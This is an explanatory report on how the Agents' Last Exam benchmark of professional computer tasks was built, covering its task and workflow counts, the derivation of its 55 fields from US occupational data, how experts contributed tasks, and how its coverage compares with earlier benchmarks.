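# How Agents' Last Exam was built: its 1,500 professional tasks, 55 fields of work, difficulty tiers and tools

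## What the exam is and what its 1,500 tasks are

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests whether AI systems can do professional work at a computer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in June 2026 with a large group of outside specialists, who supplied tasks from projects they had completed in their own jobs. In one task, the AI system has to simulate molten plastic filling a mould. In another, it has to produce a printable score from a recording of an orchestral piece. The system works on a remote machine with the relevant software installed, and when it stops, a program grades the files it has left behind. The tasks come from 55 fields of work, and their number is usually rounded to 1,500.

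Yiyou Sun, Xinyang Han and several hundred co-authors introduced the exam in a 2026 paper, whose senior author is Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They give the number of contributing experts as more than 250 in one place and more than 300 in another. Berkeley's Center for Responsible and Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) and the RDI Foundation jointly lead the project, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived page about the first version of the test.

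Sun and colleagues thank the Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute, Snorkel AI and UniPat AI for "financial and credit support". The credits presumably paid for running models. Snorkel AI, which works on data and evaluation for AI, gave its support through its Open Benchmarks Grants programme, according to its launch announcement of 9 June, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). Snorkel AI has an interest in how the exam is seen, because two of its researchers, Amanda Dsouza and Vincent Sunn Chen, are co-authors of the paper and it helped fund the work. Several of the public descriptions of the exam come from its website.

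### Benchmarks, models, harnesses and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. Many well-known benchmarks consist of questions. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000, mostly from academic subjects, and a system gets a point for each answer that matches the key. In ALE, systems do professional jobs and turn in work products such as spreadsheets, 3D models or sets of machine instructions.

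A model is the trained network itself, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It takes in text and usually images, and it produces text. To open a file or click a button, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software wrapped around the model. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model picks, returns the result, and condenses the history when it grows too long for the model to take in. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses.

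An agent is a model combined with a harness. In ALE, it receives a description of the task and some details about the machine. It then repeatedly checks the state of the machine (a screenshot, the output of a command, the contents of a file) and takes an action, until it decides that the task is done or runs out of time.

Every ALE score therefore describes a model running in a particular harness, and a statement like "GPT-5.5 scores 26% on ALE" is incomplete without the harness's name. In Sun and colleagues' main results, GPT-5.5 earned full credit on 26.2% of tasks in Codex and 20.1% in another harness, Droid. Changing the model made a larger difference. Within a single harness, OpenClaw, the share of tasks earning full credit ranged from 4.4% with Grok 4.3 to 22.8% with GPT-5.5.

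### The gap the authors wanted to fill

AI systems have beaten champions at games and done very well in mathematics olympiads and programming contests, but they have had little effect on economic output. Sun and colleagues call this a utility problem and think it is largely a problem of evaluation, because researchers improve what they can measure. Progress in computer vision sped up once ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, gave the field a common test, and practical use often followed. Finance, law, electrical engineering and manufacturing have had no comparable test for whole pieces of work.

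Existing agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which Sun put at about 7% of the US job market in a talk on 30 June 2026, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). ALE targets the part of management, finance, law, engineering and similar fields that people do through software. Sun did not claim that it covers all of the other 93%, since much of that is physical work that no software agent could do.

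Agents' Last Exam gives mostly practical reasons why nobody had already covered this work. Long pieces of real work are expensive to collect because they sit inside companies and laboratories, along with their software and data. Covering many fields requires lasting access to experts in each. The results are also hard to mark automatically when they range from financial workbooks to video clips. Earlier benchmarks usually gave up realism, breadth or automatic marking to get the rest.

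*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covers three benchmarks of paid digital work that came before ALE: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Sun and colleagues compare ALE with two of these. By their count, GDPval has about 200 tasks in 16 of ALE's 55 fields, the Remote Labor Index has about 250 in 14, and both rely on human experts for marking. ALE has tasks in all 55 fields and marks them by program. Its wider coverage, unlike the difference in marking, is partly built in, because the 55 fields are ALE's own list and its builders collected tasks to fill it.

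Brand and Burnham expected progress on the three earlier tests to go along with real usefulness. But they noted that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that whole professions could be automated. The same reservation seems to apply to ALE. Much professional work consists of finding out what the client wants, but each ALE task comes with a written description, the input files, the software and a stated deliverable. Without these, a program could not mark the result.

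The larger claim, that better tests would bring AI into these industries, rests on the precedent of ImageNet and similar cases. Better tests may well influence where researchers put their effort, but whether a law firm or a factory would adopt an agent that scores well also depends on cost, liability and trust. Sun and colleagues write that if agents pass, progress on the benchmark "may begin to register as real economic transformation." At the launch, Snorkel AI more cautiously described the exam as a measure of task completion, not a forecast for the labour market.

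### Why "last"

The name comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very hard questions. In *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked experts in every field for questions, offered a $500,000 prize pool, and said they wanted to build the world's most difficult public AI benchmark.

Sun and colleagues use "last" in two senses. The first is a threshold of competence, meaning that an agent that passes has shown it can do sustained work in a profession, whereas earlier tests only showed that it could answer questions about the profession. The second is a frontier of difficulty, with tasks at the edge of what current systems can reliably do.

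In the Snorkel AI talk, three weeks after the launch, Sun was "a little regretful" about the borrowed name. Sun said that "Agent's First Exam" would have been better, because ALE was a first real attempt to test the workflows that experts perform. Sun added that "it's definitely not the last," which fits the project's plan to add new tasks about every six months.

It also fits the scores. "Last", if it means the limit of what agents could do, described the exam in June 2026, when the best agent passed about 26% of the tasks overall and the average pass rate on the hardest group was 2.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code has since reached 38.2% overall and 15.8% on the hardest group, according to Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the first version. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on a successor, V1.1, with 47.5%, but V1.1 has a different set of tasks, so the two overall scores are not directly comparable.

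The threshold meaning does not go out of date in this way, but it is harder for the exam to meet. A pass is informative about a profession only if the exam contains enough different pieces of that profession's work, and the figure of 1,500 is a poor indicator of how many it contains.

### Workflows and instances

Sun and colleagues count 1,490 task instances and 960 task workflows in the fourth version of the paper, dated 27 October 2026. The figure of 1,500 is the number of task instances, rounded up, so the "1,500+" on Snorkel AI's archived page is slightly too high.

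Agents' Last Exam defines a workflow as one professional procedure from start to finish, as distinct from a single action. For example, taking a running cheetah from one video and placing it in the footage of a race is a workflow, because it involves following the animal from frame to frame, cutting out its outline, combining the two pictures and matching their colours, and each step depends on the others. Applying a colour filter to a video is a single action, so it would not be accepted as a task.

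An instance is one runnable case of a workflow, with its own input files and its own correct result. All the instances of a workflow share one scoring program. One example is the workflow manufacturing/gcode, named after the language that tells a computer-controlled cutting machine how to move. It has 18 instances, each for a different workpiece. In each, the agent gets a project for a part in PowerMill, a program for planning such cuts, and has to work out the path of the tool. The scoring program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything and then compares the shape of the simulated part with a hidden reference.

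The benchmark averages about 1.55 instances per workflow, but they are spread unevenly. If every workflow has at least one instance, then 530 of the 1,490 instances are additional ones for workflows already in the exam, and 17 of those belong to gcode. The remaining 513 could give a second instance to at most 513 other workflows, so at least 446 of the 960 workflows, close to half, have only one.

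The 18 workpieces in gcode test whether an agent can plan cuts reliably, since an agent that manages one by luck will probably fail on others. But they are all one kind of work, so the 960 workflows are a better measure of the exam's breadth than the 1,500 tasks. That is an average of about 17 workflows for each of the 55 fields. Sun and colleagues account for this in scoring by averaging the instances of each workflow first, then averaging the workflows within an industry, so gcode counts once.

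Agents' Last Exam defines "task", used alone, as an instance, so "1,500 tasks" is correct by that definition. But a reader who takes it to mean 1,500 different jobs will overestimate the variety by more than half.

### Where the 1,490 came from and how many were ready

Sun and colleagues divide the same 1,490 instances in two further ways, by origin and by state of release.

| Division | Group | Instances | Share of 1,490 |
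|---|---|---|---|
| By origin | External submissions | 960 | 64% |
| By origin | Commissioned tasks | 530 | 36% |
| By state | Public | 150 | 10% |
| By state | Private | 1,017 | 68% |
| By state | Awaiting quality control | 323 | 22% |

External submissions are proposals that experts sent in. Commissioned tasks are apparently ones that the team arranged for itself.

The number 960 is given for both workflows and external submissions, which are different things. A workflow is a procedure that may have many instances, while the external submissions are a subset of the instances. Sun and colleagues don't explain the match. The figure of 530 doesn't help explain it either, because subtracting either 960 from 1,490 leaves 530.

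The match could be a coincidence. It could also be that each external submission became one workflow and all the commissioned tasks are extra cases of those workflows. Or one count may have been reported by mistake in place of the other. Nothing in the paper shows which explanation is right, so it is safer to check whether each "960" refers to workflows or submissions, and not to treat one figure as confirmation of the other.

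The division by state better shows how large the exam was in practice. Only the public and private instances, 1,167 together, had been fully admitted. The other 323 still had to pass final expert review, so more than a fifth of the headline number was provisional. In a separate chart of the 55 fields, Sun and colleagues distinguish "fully-implemented instances" from expert submissions awaiting quality control. This suggests that some of the 323 were not yet runnable, although the paper defines an instance as a runnable case. In explaining their release policy, they write that 150 instances are public and the rest are in a private pool. That would put 1,340 in the pool, including the 323.

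The scores in the paper's main results come from the 150 public instances, give or take a task or two. That set has since changed in size. Snorkel AI lists 147 public tasks for the first version and 122 for V1.1.

The builders intend the whole collection to grow to 5,000 tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which gives no date. If "task" still means one instance, they need 3,510 more, and at the present ratio the finished exam would contain about 3,200 workflows. They could also reach 5,000 with much less work by adding new inputs to workflows that already have a scoring program. The number of tasks would then more than triple, but the range of work would stay nearly the same.

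## How US occupations were turned into 55 fields of work

Judging how much professional work the exam covers requires a list of the kinds of work that exist. Sun and colleagues started from two US government sources, removed most of the occupations and regrouped the rest.

US statistical agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) to count workers and measure wages by job. Its 2018 edition has 23 major groups, which divide into 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations. Each occupation has a code, a title and a short definition, but little detail about how people do the work.

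O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, has much more of this detail. Its record for an occupation includes a description, typical tasks, more general work activities, and examples of tools and software. O*NET follows the SOC codes but splits some occupations into specialisms. For example, financial quantitative analysts and fraud examiners have separate entries in O*NET but share a catch-all code for financial specialists in SOC. Because of these splits, O*NET 30.2, the version used for the exam, has 1,016 entries, compared with 867 in SOC.

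*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agent benchmarks relate to the US labour market, uses accountants to illustrate the levels. Accountants belong to the Business and Financial Operations group, which also includes budget analysts. One of the tasks O*NET lists for accountants is preparing adjusting journal entries, which correct a company's books.

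### Screening the occupations

Sun and colleagues wanted work that an agent could finish with files and software. They set three conditions: people can produce the main outputs at a computer, the work depends on expertise in the field, and it produces something a grader can evaluate objectively.

They then ran all 1,016 entries through GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each prompt contained the occupation's SOC code and title, O*NET description, task statements, work activities, and examples of the technology its workers use. They kept the prompt's wording fixed and set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0. At that setting the model picks the most probable word each time, so a second run should give nearly the same answers.

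The team merged O*NET's specialisms back into their parent SOC codes, which left 117 of the 867 codes (13.5%). These almost certainly included accountants, because balance sheets and tax returns are files that take training to prepare, and a program can compare their figures with the correct ones. The team filtered out jobs like driving, as Sun explained in the Snorkel AI talk.

Most of the other 750 occupations are presumably physical, but many of them also involve computers. Wang and colleagues counted 743 O*NET occupations with some computer use. O*NET's specialisms inflate that number by at most 149, so they can't explain most of the gap between 743 and 117. Another cause is that using a computer is a much weaker condition than producing one's main output on it. Nurses, for example, keep electronic records, but their main output is care.

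The condition about objective evaluation can exclude even work that people do entirely at a computer. A manager who settles a dispute by email does digital work, but there is no correct file to compare the result with. Wang and colleagues estimated that 88% of management work is digital, yet ALE has no domain for management. Narrower fields such as HR & Project Management cover some of this work.

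Wang and colleagues also suspected that earlier benchmarks concentrated on programming because programming tasks are easy to specify and their results are easy to verify. ALE goes far beyond programming, but its builders accepted only work with verifiable results, so the same bias probably persists within its fields. Snorkel AI calls the 55 fields "non-physical sub-industries", which is somewhat too broad because the screen also required checkable results.

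Sun and colleagues do not list the 117 codes or report that people checked a sample of the model's decisions, so it is hard to say how many of the screening decisions were wrong. A temperature of 0 makes a model consistent, but it would also repeat any mistakes consistently. Experts reviewed borderline cases at the next stage, when the team assigned codes to fields, but any occupation that the model had wrongly rejected had already been removed.

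### From 117 codes to 55 subdomains

Sun and colleagues next grouped occupation codes whose O*NET records described the same class of work. They drew the boundaries mainly by field, method and what the work produces. Language models helped research borderline assignments, and specialists in the fields reviewed those assignments. This produced 51 subdomains. Accountants, for example, would fall under Accounting & Finance.

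A classification from 2018 misses some newer kinds of work, so the team used plans and reports on where research was heading. These included the National Institutes of Health's strategic plan and the National Science Foundation's material on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductors and research. The team extended seven of the existing 51 subdomains and added four "frontier" ones, bringing the total to 55.

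Sun and colleagues do not identify the four fields they added. Quantum Computing is a likely candidate, as is AI Engineering, Safety & CS Research. In the Snorkel AI talk in June, Sun mentioned only "two frontier fields on the AI side". Sun may have left out two that have less to do with AI, or simplified for the audience. The total was already 55 in June, so if the team had added only two fields, the other 53 must have come from SOC. Four is the more reliable number because it comes from a written derivation whose figures add up.

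The 55 subdomains fall into 13 domains:

- business and finance
- computing and mathematics
- engineering
- physical sciences
- life sciences
- health and medicine
- social sciences
- law
- education and information
- visual and media arts
- agriculture and environment
- transportation
- a residual group, Other

Business and finance includes accounting, quantitative trading, sales and marketing, and supply chains. Engineering includes aerospace and mechanical engineering, civil and geospatial work, and robotics. Education and information combines educational technology with library science. The residual group includes Sports, where one task is to reconstruct the moves of a professional game of Go from a picture of the final board. This task is a reasonable test of an agent, but it doesn't clearly represent any occupation.

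For each subdomain, Sun and colleagues also prepared a "workflow landscape", a short account of who does the work, what files they start from, how the steps depend on each other and what they hand over at the end. The team wrote these accounts from field references and workflow documents, again with help from language models and expert review. They used the accounts to organise possible families of tasks and to check that the tasks they collected had realistic inputs and deliverables. A landscape therefore describes the contents of a subdomain better than its title does.

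### Why the fields are not occupations

The team pooled occupations to form subdomains, so the 55 subdomains do not correspond to 55 occupations. If all 117 SOC codes were placed, the 51 subdomains that came from SOC contain an average of about 2.3 occupations each, or more if some codes appear more than once. Sun and colleagues allow a code to repeat when an occupation's work consists of separable workflows.

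The landscapes show that a subdomain can include several occupations, some of which also appear in other subdomains. The one for Manufacturing & Industrial Operations includes at least five jobs involved in turning a computer model into a finished part: process planners choose the machines, programmers work out the cutting tool's path, industrial engineers balance the production line, controls engineers write the logic that runs it, and quality engineers decide how to inspect the result. Controls engineers also appear in Robotics & Autonomous Systems, where they tune the controllers for a robot's movements. Counting fields as occupations would therefore miss most of the jobs in manufacturing and count controls engineers twice.

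Accounting & Finance also doesn't match a single occupation. Its public tasks include extracting Apple's 2024 balance sheet from the company's annual report and preparing a US tax return from wage forms, both of which accountants do. Another is writing a memo on whether a private-equity investor should pursue the software company Zscaler, which is normally an investment analyst's job. Some of what accountants do could just as well belong in Compliance & Regulatory or in Enterprise Analytics & Planning.

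So an agent may score well in a subdomain by doing only some of its jobs well. Getting a balance sheet and a tax return right is little evidence that an agent can write an investment memo. Someone who wants to know whether agents can do an accountant's job has to look at individual tasks, possibly in several subdomains.

Sun and colleagues sometimes call the 55 groups "industries", which is confusing in a different way. They write that ALE is the first benchmark to cover "all 55 SOC/O*NET industries", but SOC classifies what people do, not what their employers produce. An accountant at a hospital and one at a mine have the same occupation in different industries. SOC and O*NET also have no relevant set of 55 categories. The team made the groups itself, and four of them came from outside both sources. This report uses "fields of work", which is less precise but accurate.

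### How evenly the tasks are spread

The 55 subdomains have 1,490 instances in total, an average of about 27 each. Sun and colleagues chart the number for every subdomain and report that all 55 have at least some. They also guarantee each subdomain a public task through Full-Spectrum, one of the difficulty tiers. A field could still have few tasks.

The tasks are spread unevenly across domains. Sun and colleagues left transportation out of their results by domain because it had so few tasks. The public sample has more than 20 tasks in computing and mathematics but only two in agriculture and environment. In manufacturing, the gcode workflow alone has 18 instances, two thirds of the average total for a subdomain.

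This affects the overall scores, because agents do much better in some domains than in others. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, averaged over several harnesses, each scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. The overall pass rate counts each public task once, so a sample with more education tasks and fewer mathematics tasks would probably have lowered it. The high agriculture score may also be a poor measure of how well agents do in that domain if it comes from only a couple of tasks.

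Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided ranking fields by economic size, and did not distribute the tasks by the number of workers in each field or their earnings. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an earlier benchmark of workplace tasks, also started from O*NET, but its developers first looked for job categories with many workers. For GDPval, OpenAI chose occupations that contribute a lot to GDP.

There is a good case for not ranking fields by employment, which would have favoured a few very common office jobs and nearly excluded small technical fields with difficult software. But without such a ranking, quantum computing and accounting each count as one field out of 55, although far more people work in accounting. Including all 55 fields therefore doesn't show what share of jobs or wages the exam covers. Since 51 of the fields come from SOC codes, anyone with the list of codes could work out that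 share from official statistics.

### The comparison with earlier benchmarks

Sun and colleagues use the 55 subdomains to compare how much other benchmarks cover. They used a language model to help match each benchmark's published categories, such as academic subjects, software applications or occupations, to the subdomains. MMLU covered the most, with 26 of the 55. Humanity's Last Exam covered 20, GDPval covered 16, and SWE-bench, which consists of programming problems from public code repositories, covered five. They report that 16 major benchmarks together leave 13 subdomains uncovered.

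This count is generous to the earlier benchmarks because questions about law in MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam can count as coverage of legal work, even though they don't require drafting or reviewing a document. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the two that do require finished work, cover at most 30 subdomains between them, and fewer if they overlap. If only those two are counted, ALE fills a gap of more than 13 subdomains.

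Measuring coverage by ALE's 55 fields favours ALE, though, because its builders collected tasks to fill them. GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations but cover 16 of these fields, partly because the fields are broader than occupations and perhaps also because some of the occupations don't fit any field. If coverage were measured by GDPval's 44 occupations instead, GDPval would cover all of them and ALE would presumably cover fewer, since they include nurses and social workers.

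The matching is also difficult to check. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the model's decisions agreed with a person's or name the 13 empty subdomains. Their comparison table includes only 11 of the 16 earlier benchmarks, one of them without a count, so readers cannot use it to work out what the 16 cover together. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun said that manufacturing had been "completely absent from prior benchmarks". That seems too strong, because GDPval has tasks from industrial engineers in manufacturing firms. It may be true of narrower work, such as simulating a mould or planning the path of a cutting tool.

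### An independent count

Wang and colleagues measured the coverage of 43 agent benchmarks against O*NET itself, including its physical jobs, rather than ALE's categories. For each benchmark, they drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added almost nothing to its coverage. This left 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to classify. They then gave GPT-5 the text of each sampled task and the O*NET categories, and asked for every category that applied.

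Sun and colleagues also tested the method by having two people review the labels of 90 randomly chosen tasks. Agreement between the people and the model was 90.9% for fields of work. The sample is fairly small, but this is more testing than they report for either their screen of occupations or their comparison of benchmarks.

Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the fields. This apparently means 13 of O*NET's 23 job families, since the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of families. Some of the missing families must be physical work that few builders of software agents would try to test. The shortage of examples from mostly digital fields is more telling. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7% and law for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimated that at least 70% of the work in each is digital. The examples were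 concentrated in computing and mathematics.

This supports the general argument for ALE. Its domains for law and engineering address gaps that other researchers found with a different method. Whether exactly 13 of the 55 subdomains were empty is another matter, and the two studies differ a good deal on individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Share of ALE's 55 subdomains (Sun and colleagues) | Share of O*NET's 23 job families (Wang and colleagues) |
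|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 29% | 48% |
| Remote Labor Index | 25% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench | 11% | 39% |
| OSWorld | 9% | 30% |
| SWE-bench | 9% | 13% |
| WebArena | 7% | 39% |

Some of the differences have simple explanations. A benchmark can more easily cover a large share of 23 broad families than of 55 narrower fields. Wang and colleagues had only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, while Sun and colleagues counted about 250. The two studies also used different versions of Terminal-Bench.

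WebArena's results are harder to explain. It tests agents on a handful of websites, and it has the lowest share in the ALE column but ties for second in the other. The likely reason is that Sun and colleagues matched its published categories, which are the websites, while Wang and colleagues looked at what each task requires. A single shopping site can involve sales, customer service and stock control. But Wang and colleagues also let a task count for several fields, and 77.1% of tasks did, so a brief lookup in a sales system could count as coverage of sales. Their method probably overstates how well the benchmarks test these fields, and Sun and colleagues' method may miss work that the benchmarks contain.

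Wang and colleagues distinguish between a task that is relevant to a field and one that represents it. A simplified accounting task, for example, can leave out most of what makes accounting difficult. ALE's builders tried to address this by asking people in the field for whole workflows. A count of fields doesn't measure whether the tasks capture those workflows.

The study also has a second scale, for skills shared by many occupations. The benchmarks did better on this scale, with 85.4% coverage, but they were heavily concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers. They included very little interaction with other people, although most jobs depend on it. ALE's builders grouped work by field, method and product, so their count would not reveal a gap of this kind. In all 55 fields, an agent doing an ALE task works alone from a written description.

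## Where the tasks came from and who wrote them

Sun and colleagues filled the 55 fields mostly with proposals from outside specialists, and set three requirements for admitting them.

### The three requirements

The first requirement is representativeness, meaning that a task should match how professionals work, including the software they would choose. For example, Sun and colleagues write that architects turning a flat blueprint into a 3D model would typically use SolidWorks or Rhino, not AutoCAD, an older drafting program. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun gave the same example but attributed the practice to structural engineers. SolidWorks is a slightly odd choice for either profession, since it is best known for designing mechanical parts. People outside a field can easily get such details wrong, which is a good reason to ask practitioners.

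The tasks are meant to represent professional work, but agents can use any method to complete them. Sun said that in some biology tasks, agents ignored the 3D brain viewer, worked on the files through typed commands and still passed. A pass therefore shows that an agent can produce the same result as a professional, though perhaps by a method no professional would use.

The second requirement is complexity. Moving the running cheetah into a race video qualifies because it takes several steps that depend on one another, while applying one colour filter does not. It is less clear how long a task should take. Sun and colleagues ask for "substantial time" and elsewhere give a range of hours to weeks, while Snorkel AI told contributors that a strong task takes experts "days, not minutes". Sun and colleagues do not report how long experts spent on each task. At least one public task seems to take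 much less than a day, since an accountant could probably extract Apple's one-page balance sheet in under an hour.

The third requirement is that the result can be verified, either by a program or with an unambiguous rubric tied to something observable in the output. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is nothing to compare the new game with. They accept a task to rebuild an existing game, mota.exe, in RPG Maker XP, because a grader can make the same moves in both versions and compare the maps, characters and events.

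A task can have several right answers and still be verifiable, as long as someone can say in advance what would count as correct. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun said that experts can set a range for a numerical result, and any answer within it earns full credit. In the gcode tasks, many tool paths can pass because the scoring program does not compare them with a single correct path.

### Recruitment and the submission form

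A 15-person advisory committee guided the search for specialists, who proposed tasks through a form on the project's website. According to Snorkel AI, experts could contribute their workflows without writing code, while researchers and engineers could build complete, runnable tasks themselves.

Sun and colleagues asked experts to upload past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each proposal needed five parts, which the finished task on injection moulding illustrates:

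| Part | Example from the moulding task |
|---|---|
| Description in ordinary language | Apply the given settings to a mould with four cavities, run the simulation and report the results |
| Input files | A project with the mould's geometry and material, a file of process settings and an empty results template |
| Software | Moldex3D, a program that simulates injection moulding |
| Expected output | The saved project and a results file with pressures, clamping force, times, volume and weight |
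| Evaluation | Compare each number with a hidden reference, allowing a difference of 1% |

AI tools on the website helped experts revise their proposals until all five parts were complete. The tools made the form easier to fill in for people who had never written a benchmark task, but also gave AI some influence over the tasks. Sun and colleagues do not name the tools or say how much AI-written wording remained.

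### What contributors received

Snorkel AI advertised that "qualifying" contributors whose tasks entered the exam would become co-authors of the paper, and that high-impact contributions could earn money from a pool of more than $100,000. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had offered the same combination of rewards for Humanity's Last Exam, inviting people who submitted successful questions to become co-authors.

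Snorkel AI did not explain what a contributor had to do to qualify for authorship. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands, has a clearer system, in which contributors need six points and each accepted task earns two. Someone who only writes tasks therefore needs to have three accepted.

The money was modest for the work involved. An equal split of the $100,000 pool among the 960 external submissions would have paid about $104 each. The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam comes to about $200 per question, although writing a question usually takes much less work than preparing a project with its files and marking rules. Neither pool was meant to be shared equally, so these averages only give a sense of scale.

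The main reward for most ALE contributors was probably authorship. This matters much more to a doctoral student or a professor, whose career depends on publications, than to an accountant or a mould designer. People in companies may also need their employer's permission to share a project. The incentives therefore favoured academics, who are prominent among the contributors.

### Who the experts were

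Of the 118 affiliations listed in the paper's fourth version, about 76 are universities and only 28 are companies. Sun and colleagues nevertheless call the contributors "industry experts" in the abstract and "practitioners" later in the paper, which suggests people who mostly work in companies. The listed companies include HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software; nTop, which makes engineering design software; and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Snorkel AI's archived page also names Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Adobe and Oracle.

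These numbers don't show what share of the people work at universities, because the list includes each institution only once, however many contributors it has. Berkeley accounts for more than 40 of the people credited with contributing data. The list gives only contributors' institutions, so it doesn't show how many practise the profession their task represents and how many are AI researchers.

Berkeley RDI credited "100+ industry partners" in an older description of the project on *agenthle-news*, a mailing list that still uses the exam's earlier name, Agent-HLE. The paper lists fewer than a third as many companies. Some companies may have helped without wanting credit, or "partners" may include individuals and universities.

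How much this matters depends on the field. Much scientific work takes place at universities, so a neuroscientist who analyses brain scans is a practitioner. Academics are less obvious authors for tasks in accounting, law or manufacturing, although some have worked in those professions. For manufacturing, Sun said in the Snorkel AI talk that the team had "worked directly with manufacturers" and got real workflows and data from them.

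The advisory committee is even more academic. Sun and colleagues describe its members as "leading industry professionals and expert practitioners", but 13 of the 15 are at universities or research institutes. The two exceptions are Yamini Rangan of HubSpot and Bradley Rothenberg of nTop. The committee includes specialists in climate science, chemistry, medicine, transport and architecture, but apparently no lawyer or accountant, which may have made it harder to recruit practitioners in law and accounting. The exam does include tasks from both fields, but Sun and colleagues do not say who wrote which task.

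### Whether every task was a completed project

Sun and colleagues write that ALE "draws every task from a real project completed by one of 300+ practitioners." At the launch, Snorkel AI also said each task was a project that an expert had "already shipped". This is probably true of many tasks, since the team asked for past projects and Sun spoke of "real blueprints from real factories", but it is much harder to show for all of them.

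The claim is hardest to confirm for the 530 commissioned tasks. Sun and colleagues use the word "commissioned" in a chart caption but never define it, and they explain only how tasks were made from proposals sent through the form. The team may have asked experts in fields with too few submissions for their past projects, in which case the claim could still hold. But it may also have had people write new tasks, or added cases to existing workflows, and those cases could involve a part or a document that no expert had worked on before.

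The same chart shows first-review verdicts for the external submissions but not for the 530 commissioned tasks. This suggests that the commissioned tasks entered the exam by a different route, which the chart doesn't show. For these tasks, only the authors' own statement supports the claim about completed projects.

Other tasks rely on published material. Sun and colleagues call these tasks "source-grounded" and explain that public papers, datasets and standards can supply the input files, the labels or even the reference output. They cite two example papers, both about monitoring ships, but do not say how many tasks are source-grounded.

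One public radiology task seems to fit the description. The agent receives nine chest X-rays from a National Institutes of Health collection. Each has two boxes drawn around an area of possible lung collapse, and the agent has to choose the better box. In a finance task, the agent uses public data to rebuild the Fama-French factors, monthly figures that economists use to explain the returns on shares.

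Researchers do both, so the tasks can be realistic even if nobody had completed those exact projects. Using public material also avoids the need for confidential files, which a hospital or bank would rarely let an employee upload. An expert could keep the procedure from a private project and replace its files with public ones. But the replacement files may lack the errors and undocumented conventions that make an organisation's own records difficult to use.

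A few public tasks look as if they were written as tests from the start. In one, the agent has to write a program that prices options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The task has three levels, beginning with a check against the Black-Scholes formula, a standard textbook result. In another, the agent plays a company's internal assistant and replies to prepared conversations with staff about HR and computer problems. This task is classed as HR & Project Management, but it looks more like a chatbot test than a project an HR manager would have completed. It could have come from someone who builds such assistants, but then it would belong to a different field.

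Sun and colleagues' account supports the claim that outside experts proposed most of the tasks and based many of them on their own past work. It does not describe any check that these projects had been finished, such as confirmation from a client or employer.

### How other benchmarks found their tasks

The Remote Labor Index has better evidence that its tasks were real jobs, because they come from projects that clients paid for on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. But companies do much of their work internally, which probably helps explain why the index covers so few of ALE's fields.

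SWE-bench also uses work that people had already completed, and anyone can look up the original problem and the programmers' solution. Few other professions keep public records of this kind, so the method would be hard to extend to law or manufacturing.

ProSoftArena, a test of agents in professional software, had 12 experts and took some of its tasks from manuals and tutorials. These are a convenient source of correct procedures, but tutorials often teach one feature at a time, so many of their exercises would probably be too simple for ALE.

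Sun and colleagues list "curators" as the source of tasks for several other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, and "industry experts" for ALE. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Terminal-Bench accepts tasks from outside contributors, and many people who can write a good command-line task presumably use the command line at work. ALE's use of industry experts is more distinctive in fields such as manufacturing, where benchmark builders would be unlikely to know the work themselves.

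GDPval is the closest comparison. Experts from 44 occupations contributed its tasks, and Sun and colleagues give its source as "industry experts" too, so ALE isn't unusual in asking professionals for their work. But human experts mark GDPval, so it can include work whose quality only a person can judge, while ALE's contributors had to find work that a grader could check against criteria fixed in advance.

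### What the verifiability requirement leaves out

Snorkel AI told contributors that open-ended work with "infinite valid outputs" was unsuitable. This restriction has affected the creative fields most. In one animation task, the agent copies a person's movements from a video onto a 3D singer. In a visual-effects task, it cuts a filmed bird out of its green background and places it over a sky to match a given picture. In the game task, it likewise copies a game instead of designing one.

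Animators and game developers do a lot of work like this, so the tasks are realistic. But someone else has already decided what the result should look like, so an agent could do well on all of them without being able to invent a game that anyone would want to play.

ALE can include design work when someone can write down the conditions a good design has to meet. In one public task, the agent redesigns a company's approval process so that it keeps working when a manager's post falls vacant just before a sales promotion. Many designs might work, but the agent receives business rules and scenarios that limit what counts as a solution.

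Sun and colleagues also allow written reports if a language model can mark them against a rubric. This suits a task like finding factual inconsistencies between four Chinese regulatory filings about the same share transfer. It suits an investment memo less well. A rubric can cover whether the memo has the right figures and discusses the main risks, but two memos could meet every criterion and one could still give much better advice.

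Agents' Last Exam leaves out work that depends heavily on taste or persuasion, or whose value becomes clear only later, such as designing an original advertising campaign, negotiating a contract or choosing a research question. There is a good argument for leaving it out. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun said that when a language model judges something truly subjective, agreement is low and the results are unreliable. Human judges could mark some of this work, but they are expensive and often disagree too.

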